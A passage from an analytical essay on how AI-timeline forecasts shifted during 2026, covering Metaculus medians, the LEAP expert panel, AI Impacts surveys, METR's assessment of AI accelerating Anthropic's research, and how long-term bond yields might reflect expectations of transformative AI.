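Waiting alone doesn't explain both shifts in the median under either assumption. The median slipped by six months in the two or three months to the end of October, then by ten months over the next nine. If the monthly chance is constant, the crowd must have reacted in the autumn to news that pointed to a later arrival, soon after GPT-5 had led Greenblatt to push back his own dates. If the distribution has the long tail, waiting explains the autumn shift, but news that pointed to an earlier arrival must have slowed the slippage afterwards. The median alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

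The resolution criteria probably affect forecasts too. The question requires a single system that can pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize and answer 90% of a set of difficult pronoun puzzles. The system must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training, and learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, and AI companies have little reason to teach their best model an old video game. A forecaster can therefore be very impressed by new models and still expect the question to stay open until somebody arranges a demonstration that meets the criteria.

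The other Metaculus question supports this explanation. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI in general, they should have delayed both dates. Instead, they moved the median for the harder milestone eight months earlier, apparently in response to better models, and the gap between the medians shrank from 68 months to 50. But eight months is a small change in a median more than six years away, and it could be noise.

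New participants are a weaker explanation. The number of forecasters on the general AI question grew from about 1,800 in late 2025 to about 1,900 in July 2026. If all hundred newcomers had given later dates than everyone else, and every forecast counted equally, the new median would be only at about the 53rd percentile of the old forecasts. But the totals don't show how many existing forecasters had updated recently, so a change in who was active remains possible.

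### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A panel avoids part of this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP. LEAP launched with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

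The first question it repeated was about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The institute asked in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found these average expected levels:

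| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters started lower than experts and closed about half the gap. In summer 2025, the level that most superforecasters considered likeliest was "technology of the decade", though only 38% chose it. By the following spring, the most common choice was "technology of the century", at 43%.

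Participants disagreed more than the averages show. Of all participants, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, but some of them may still have changed their minds considerably, because credit cards and electricity are only one level apart.

Over nine months, the experts' average probability that AI would be at least a technology of the century rose from 63% to 70%, though not exactly the same experts answered each time. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 for the news in that period.

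The panel's AGI dates come only from spring 2026, so they can't be compared over time. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both medians assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups thought 80% likely.

In the same survey, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This passed the public's median and came within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

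The forecasts suggest why. Growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December requires doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already switched to doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months that April. Experts expected much slower growth after December, since their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Even if that meant the first day of 2030, the horizon would double only every 29 months between 3.4 hours and 8. A group's medians need not match any one person's forecast, but the difference in growth rates is large. If the Mythos figure doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

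### A share of votes reported as a probability

The panel's launch report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. But titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", rather than "moderate" or "slow", as the best match at the end of 2030.

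A forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" will answer 30% whether she is 99% sure of that share or only 51% sure, so her answer is an expected share of votes, not a probability. A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing a third question, the chance that the panel would choose "rapid".

titotal shows how far these can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. Her best guess at the share of votes also depends on the scoring. The institute penalises squared errors, which in a similar example makes about 35% the best answer. A penalty on absolute errors would make it about 20%.

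Few panelists probably did this calculation, since the survey was long and the question ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster acknowledged misreading it. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended asking about the panel's future opinion, because they can score such forecasts, and maintained that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. That seems right for the report as a whole, which contains 18 questions, but this was one of the few about AI progress in general. Correcting the wording also can't show what people meant when they answered.

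titotal recommends asking people directly how likely rapid progress is, and asking separately how they expect the panel to vote. This would also help with revisions. If the average answer to the existing question rose from 23% to 30%, panelists might have become more optimistic about AI, or they might just have noticed their colleagues becoming more optimistic.

The panel's AGI question is better worded because it calls for a probability. But the forecast date is still when panelists agree, not when a system arrives, so the date would be later if they were slow to agree.

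Forecasters may also give early dates on a question that researchers can score for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, two years before the median expert's date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of those giving early dates thought such a win would mean little, because the human score dates from 2024, many questions concern sport, weather or financial data, and some AI system might pass by luck after repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the comments come from the panelists.

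### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has asked published AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. In 2016, researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives that date as 2059 in the 2022 survey (other accounts imply 2060), then 2047 and 2042 in the next two. AI Impacts separately asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

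| Survey answered | Every task | Years away | Every occupation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The forecast date hardly moved in the six years to 2022. It moved twelve or thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that.

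The wording of the question affects the estimated date much more than it affects how far researchers revise it. In the latest survey, the dates for tasks and occupations are 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio the researchers who ran it can't fully explain why. Yet between 2022 and 2023 the estimated time remaining fell by a little over a third for both questions, and by the next survey it had fallen by a further 25% for tasks and 20% for occupations. Even if both dates are wrong, the surveys show that researchers cut their estimates of the time remaining by roughly half in a little over two years.

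The respondents differ from survey to survey. About 700 people took part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when AI Impacts began inviting researchers from six publication venues instead of two, according to its *FAQ*. The largest revision therefore coincided with a change in the sample. The five-year shift that followed is a cleaner comparison because AI Impacts again used six venues. For that survey, it received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues. If those researchers expect AI sooner than academics do, the survey's estimated date is too late.

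Readers also get these revisions late. AI Impacts collected the latest survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview all came out in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, still cites 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey. Researchers had given that answer more than two years earlier, and another group had since answered 2042. Anyone who compares a survey's publication date with a model release could mistake an old opinion for a calm reaction to the release.

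### Todd's scoring of near-term forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

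He was open about his own mistakes. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. Several of the figures he gave for the end of 2026 turned out too low. He also scored five formal forecasts:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
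| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 | seems on track |
| Work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |
| Leading AI companies' annualized revenue | $225 billion by end of 2026 | possibly too high |

Three of the forecasts are still within the ranges he gave, and the two that missed predicted progress that was too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the fast and slow trends. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady trend, a score that took some time to go from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20% in about the same time, but he had expected it to reach something closer to 12%.

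The panel's other members mostly did worse on the two benchmarks. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd counts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 as an apparent solution, although mathematicians may need years to validate it. He had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. The 2054 date is also strange because researchers in the same survey expected machines to outperform people at every task, presumably including proving theorems, by 2042.

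Todd mainly scored questions that he had answered himself, then looked at how other groups had answered them. This protects against one kind of selection, since he had committed to his numbers before he knew the results. But five questions are very few, and they aren't independent, since whatever made models better at difficult mathematics probably also helped them with competitive programming. The exercise is good evidence that these groups underestimated benchmark progress in 2025 and 2026, but weak evidence about who forecasts best in general.

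Different questions could have led to a different verdict. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on benchmarks. But they overestimated growth in computing power and publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd himself notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

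"Almost everyone" is also too strong, even for benchmarks. In a survey reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for a test of AI research engineering were also about right, while those for a cybersecurity test were 20 percentage points too low. So at least one group anticipated the 2025 FrontierMath score, whereas Todd forecast only 32% for a year later.

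His verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check. They didn't answer the panel's questions, and their public predictions rarely include probabilities or exact criteria. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Whether this was slightly early or badly wrong depends on what he meant by intelligence. A rule that accepts a six-month prediction if it comes true within eighteen months is also generous.

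### Did near-term misses change long-range forecasts?

Superforecasters provide the best evidence that forecasters revised their long-range estimates after near-term capability news. According to Todd, they underestimated near-term progress more than experts did, then raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts. He also puts the public among the groups that underestimated progress most, but the public's estimate barely changed. Evidently, people who underestimate progress revise their forecasts for 2040 only if they notice the error and think benchmark scores are relevant to those forecasts.

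AI researchers' revisions also don't look like simple corrections of past mistakes. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the forecasts, overall, "just right". Researchers still moved their long-range date twelve or thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Perhaps ChatGPT changed their expectations of later systems in a way that a list of separate milestones could not capture. Their wrong forecast about mathematics can't yet have affected the published date, because they gave both answers in the same survey.

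Nobody can say how far the LEAP panel's AGI date moved, because there is no earlier answer to compare with 2050 or 2047. The Metaculus median for general AI moved eight months earlier over the nine months to July 2026. That shift was about half the size of Kokotajlo's or Lifland's revision of April 2026.

Group averages also can't show whether the panelists whose forecasts were furthest off were the ones who revised. The institute could find out by comparing each panelist's time-horizon forecast, which it can score after December 2026, with the date that person next gives for AGI. It would have to ask the AGI question in the same words as before.

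## How forecasters responded to METR's November 2026 report

Changes in experts' views took months or years to appear in the surveys. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved some of its dates by a year or more within five days of the publication of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Other well-known forecasters reacted almost as quickly, although Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

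### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

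Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR had good reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and much past progress came from more computing power, so a large speedup would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

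The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Three of the models used for that estimate were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4, and reports that they finished training between July and October.

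METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method matters at least as much, as Brinsa and Lorica (2026) both report in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
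| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times |

Most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the baseline too low. If its earlier pace was 20% below what it could normally have sustained, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.5. However, the newest unreleased models continued the steeper trend, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

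METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Part of the reasoning, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not account for how long it had lasted. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas.

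In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, progress could be only twice as fast, because the supply of chips still limits how quickly experiments can be run.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data.

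### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Project's model predicts how much AI speeds up AI progress, so the project's forecasters had to separate that effect from METR's total. Lifland and colleagues estimated the speedup from AI at 1.7 times.

METR's 80% can mean two slightly different things. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, then progress would be 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8 times as fast because of AI. If AI and the other causes multiply each other, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The difference is trivial beside the uncertainty in METR's two inputs, as the second method shows when applied to other values:

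| Overall pace | AI's share | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 50% | 1.4 times |
| 2 times | 80% | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.4 times |

Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central figures were well above that range, but if the true pace is 1.3 or 1.4 times the old one, his expectation was about right.

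Lifland and colleagues emphasise that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Some progress comes from adding computing power, which doesn't grow faster because staff work faster. If added computing power accounted for half of the old pace, the other half would have to run 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7. Employees' productivity would have to rise even more than that, because experiments would slow them down.

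In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does not speed up progress this much until about April 2027, so by METR's estimate, reality is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the same team had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Both comparisons can be right, because the August one covered many kinds of prediction and the new one covers only how much AI speeds up progress. But that speedup drives most of the scenario's later events.

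The project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs from August, which were the most aggressive on the team. Either something improbable had happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate was too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model in their post but reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

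### The new dates for automated research

The team then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using one filtered version of its model and several simpler methods.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported productivity gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
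| Extend the growing productivity gain from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method is the most striking because it only requires progress to continue at its recent pace, with no further speedup from automation. But it does need estimates of AI's current research taste, which is harder to test than coding, and of the level that would make human researchers unnecessary.

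In the last method, the team discarded every simulation in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the typical surviving simulation, AI had already matched a median human researcher's taste by September. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining simulations.

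Filtering this way treats the 1.7 figure as certain. It keeps a small, extreme group of simulations, and if AI is actually speeding up progress by 1.3 times, the correct ones are among those discarded. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because two of them extrapolate Anthropic's own figures on productivity and automation, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that employees may overstate their gains.

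All the forecasters on the team now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. After their April revision, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had been around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

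In August, Kokotajlo had forecast the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, for November 2027. He now expects the harder milestone at about that time or sooner. This was the third time in 2026 that both men had moved their dates earlier, which may suggest that they had been under-reacting to news but could just as well be one run of surprises.

Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they set their new dates, and that assumption was more doubtful than usual. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so their forecast might help cause a slowdown that their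 dates don't account for.

### Cotra, Christiano and Davidson

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. The day after METR's assessment, she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

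Whether AI speeds up a company's R&D by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1 matters for the company's obligations but has little effect on a forecast. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. Brinsa recounts that the private version put its central estimate just below 2, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

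Cotra also wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. At a steady pace of twice the old rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in the next year as it used to make in two. If the pace doubled again over that year, it would make about 2.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate. Reaching superintelligence by then would probably require the pace to rise faster still, with each improvement in AI bringing the next one sooner.

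METR's index data only partly support the compounding story. The 1.9 figure describes a single, faster pace since October 2025, not a pace that has kept rising. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had increased again recently, and its view that AI's share of the acceleration had grown since late 2025 fits the story. But if the total pace stayed the same while AI's share grew, the contribution from other causes must have shrunk. A forecaster who extrapolates only AI's growing contribution would miss that decline.

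Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks about the situation. Mother Jones quotes him, speaking in a personal capacity, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier even among people worried about extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years. "A reasonable chance" is too vague to show how much he had changed his estimate.

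In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt had said he would bring his dates forward sharply if there were a fourfold gain across everything employees do. The Slack polls did not meet that condition, since someone who estimates a 12-fold gain in her own work may be leaving out meetings, waiting and dead ends. METR's estimate of overall progress is closer to what he wanted to know.

The most useful distinction came from Davidson. A forecaster can conclude that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, or that once it does, progress will keep accelerating until AI is superintelligent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong revision towards the first and only a moderate one towards the second, which he analysed as a loop with three stages:

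- **More capable AI does more research work.** He revised strongly here, since a moderate rise in capability had produced a large rise in useful labour.
- **More research work adds to total research effort.** He revised only a little. A doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but computing power could still run short later.
- **More research effort makes AI more capable.** He revised somewhat, because some of the recent progress came from AI simply being easier to improve than he had thought.

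He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should revise more on the third stage, because something must have made progress faster. This holds only if progress did get faster. A reader who attributes much of the 1.9 to a slow baseline or the choice of benchmarks has less acceleration to explain at any stage.

Some of this evidence was public well before November. Anthropic had already reported a significant speed-up in August, and in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it put the figure at 1.5 times or more. Forecasters who believed those statements should have revised their estimates earlier and had less to learn from METR. Waiting was defensible, since a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to make its technology look impressive. Those who waited learned in November mainly that outsiders with access to the data agreed. That justifies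 a revision, but a smaller one than if the acceleration itself had been news.

### Slower growth on real work

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes the most detailed case against the new dates. OpenAI and Google have each published how often their models complete real tasks of different lengths inside the company. Naam puts the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The horizons he derives from benchmark scores are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

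A fixed 33-fold gap would delay a forecast without overturning it, because closing the gap takes about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work lengthened much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would suggest. But that is only four months of data from one company, and OpenAI changed its method for the November release. Naam's estimate of the growth rate is therefore open to the same doubt as METR's estimates of recent acceleration.

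His figures also measure something different from METR's. The horizon measures what AI can complete alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helped people work faster. An assistant that reliably handles 16-minute tasks could save a research team a lot of time if it does hundreds of them a day. A short horizon on real work is therefore weak evidence against a doubled pace at Anthropic. It's better evidence against full automation in 2027, because the Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without the people who now choose, check and combine those short tasks.

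OpenAI's November data are a more direct challenge. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, using a measure similar to the one behind METR's headline figure. OpenAI's employees still found AI valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day.

If AI were now doubling the pace of research, OpenAI should presumably see a similar speedup, since its models are also very capable. Anthropic may use AI better, or it may have been partly catching up with its competitors, as Naam argues. Catching up would also explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes competitors' models. A company that is catching up can copy methods that others have shown to work, but it has to slow down once it takes the lead. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant for forecasting when anyone will first automate AI research.

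Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one of these inputs, training compute. Anthropic also hired people and bought chips for experiments, and the public cannot see how METR weighed those against AI's contribution. The 80% share attributed to AI is therefore the least secure step between METR's data and the new dates. If the share were 50%, AI's contribution would fall from 1.7 times to 1.4 times.

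### Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding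 up research.

Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress. McCandlish's reason for the redactions is plausible for a description of new training methods, but harder to accept for the evidence on AI's share of the acceleration. Anthropic could perhaps have published some of that evidence as rough totals. Even Cotra, who drew some of the most alarming conclusions, agreed that the debate most urgently needs much more concrete evidence of better quality.

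Readers who can't examine the evidence themselves have to consider who examined it. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR as funded by donations and not paid by AI companies, although they give it access to their models and free usage. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw from the work. Mother Jones also notes that METR depends on companies' goodwill for access, and that some of its staff have close social ties to those companies' employees.

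These are reasons for some caution, but they don't clearly suggest exaggeration. A finding of rapid self-improvement might excite investors before Anthropic's planned share sale, but it might just as easily attract regulators' attention. The larger worry is that METR found much of the redacted evidence open to several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let outsiders look for mistakes, but it might not have narrowed the estimate much.

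### How far to move

In an invented example, a forecaster gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 before she sees the report. Her estimate would be 55% if she were certain that AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, and 10% if she were certain that the speed-up was much smaller. These three estimates are consistent only if she gives the larger speed-up a one in nine chance.

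Her new forecast depends on how much more probable METR's findings are if the large speed-up is real than if it isn't.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance that the speed-up is real | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 33% | 25% |
| 8 | 50% | 33% |
| 16 | 67% | 40% |

A ratio of 2 seems too low, because METR's researchers saw far more than the public did and had expected diminishing returns to make such a finding unlikely. But 16 seems too high, because the team was not unanimous and its estimate can drop to 1.1 under other reasonable assumptions. Something between 4 and 8 would be reasonable for someone who has seen only the public version. OpenAI's figures are evidence against AI speeding up research this much. If they are half as probable with such a speedup as without it, a forecaster who had reached 33% should go back to 25%.

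She would still have raised her estimate by two-thirds within a month, a large revision. But she would not be close to saying that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027. In this example, she would have to be near-certain about the 1.7 to say that. Lifland and colleagues started from earlier dates than she did and cite evidence besides METR's, so their conclusion isn't unreasonable. But at least the filtered model leaves out the possibility that METR is wrong, and a reader who adopts their dates should add some uncertainty to account for it.

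Forecasters may be able to tell fairly soon which view is right. If the change is lasting, Anthropic's coming models should stay on the steeper trend line. Two or three models falling back towards the old trend would suggest a temporary jump. Anthropic has also promised its own analysis, which will be less independent than METR's but may reveal some of the redacted evidence.

The May 2027 estimate could test whether AI's acceleration of progress is compounding. Under the project's stricter filter, the estimated speed-up was 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November, so the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7. If it grew by the same factor again, the speed-up would be about 3.5 times by May 2027. An estimate still near 1.7 would not contradict METR's finding, but it would count heavily against the 2027 dates that rely on acceleration feeding itself. It would not count against the straight-line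 method, which doesn't assume this feedback.

Assessing OpenAI by the same methods would help show whether Anthropic was catching up or had found better ways to use AI. Monthly figures from OpenAI on real work would test Naam's claim that the gap is widening. The most informative result would be evidence that AI can choose and complete valuable research projects at Anthropic without human direction. METR found early signs of such work, but nearly all of the speed-up it described still depended on people.

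## How bond yields respond to new AI models

Bond investors lend money for ten, twenty or thirty years, so their expectations for those years affect the interest rate they will accept. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until the borrower repays. The repayment is fixed, so the yield falls when the price rises. The US government sells ordinary bonds, known as Treasuries, and bonds whose payments rise with inflation, known as TIPS. The yield on TIPS is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

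### Why both growth and catastrophe should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly.

A person who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will mean less to her then than it does today. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has even less reason to save. If most people hold either expectation, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate rises.

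Uncertainty about AI's effect on incomes lowers interest rates because people save more as a precaution. Someone who thinks AI might make her rich but might also take her job will worry more about losing the job, because an extra dollar is worth more to her when she has less money.

Leaving uncertainty aside, the argument gives a simple formula:

real rate = impatience + risk aversion × growth + yearly chance of an outcome that makes savings worthless

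Impatience is how strongly people prefer to spend now even if they expect their income to stay the same. Risk aversion here measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Savings could become worthless because everyone has died, or because AI has made everything so plentiful that nobody needs money.

The formula comes from pricing a bond that pays one dollar, after inflation, in h years:

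price = e^(−ρh) × e^(−γgh) × e^(−δh)

The first factor discounts for waiting, where ρ is impatience. The second reflects the lower value of a dollar to richer people, where γ is risk aversion and g is growth. The third is the chance that the dollar will still be worth having, where δ is the yearly chance that savings become worthless. The yield is the rate r for which e^(−rh) equals the price, so r = ρ + γg + δ. If growth is uncertain from year to year, with variance V, r is lower by ½γ²V.

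Suppose investors raise their estimate of the chance that savings become worthless within ten years from 10% to 20%. Spread over ten years, a 10% chance is 1.05% a year (−ln(0.9)/10), and a 20% chance is 2.23% a year (−ln(0.8)/10). The ten-year yield therefore rises by about 1.2 percentage points.

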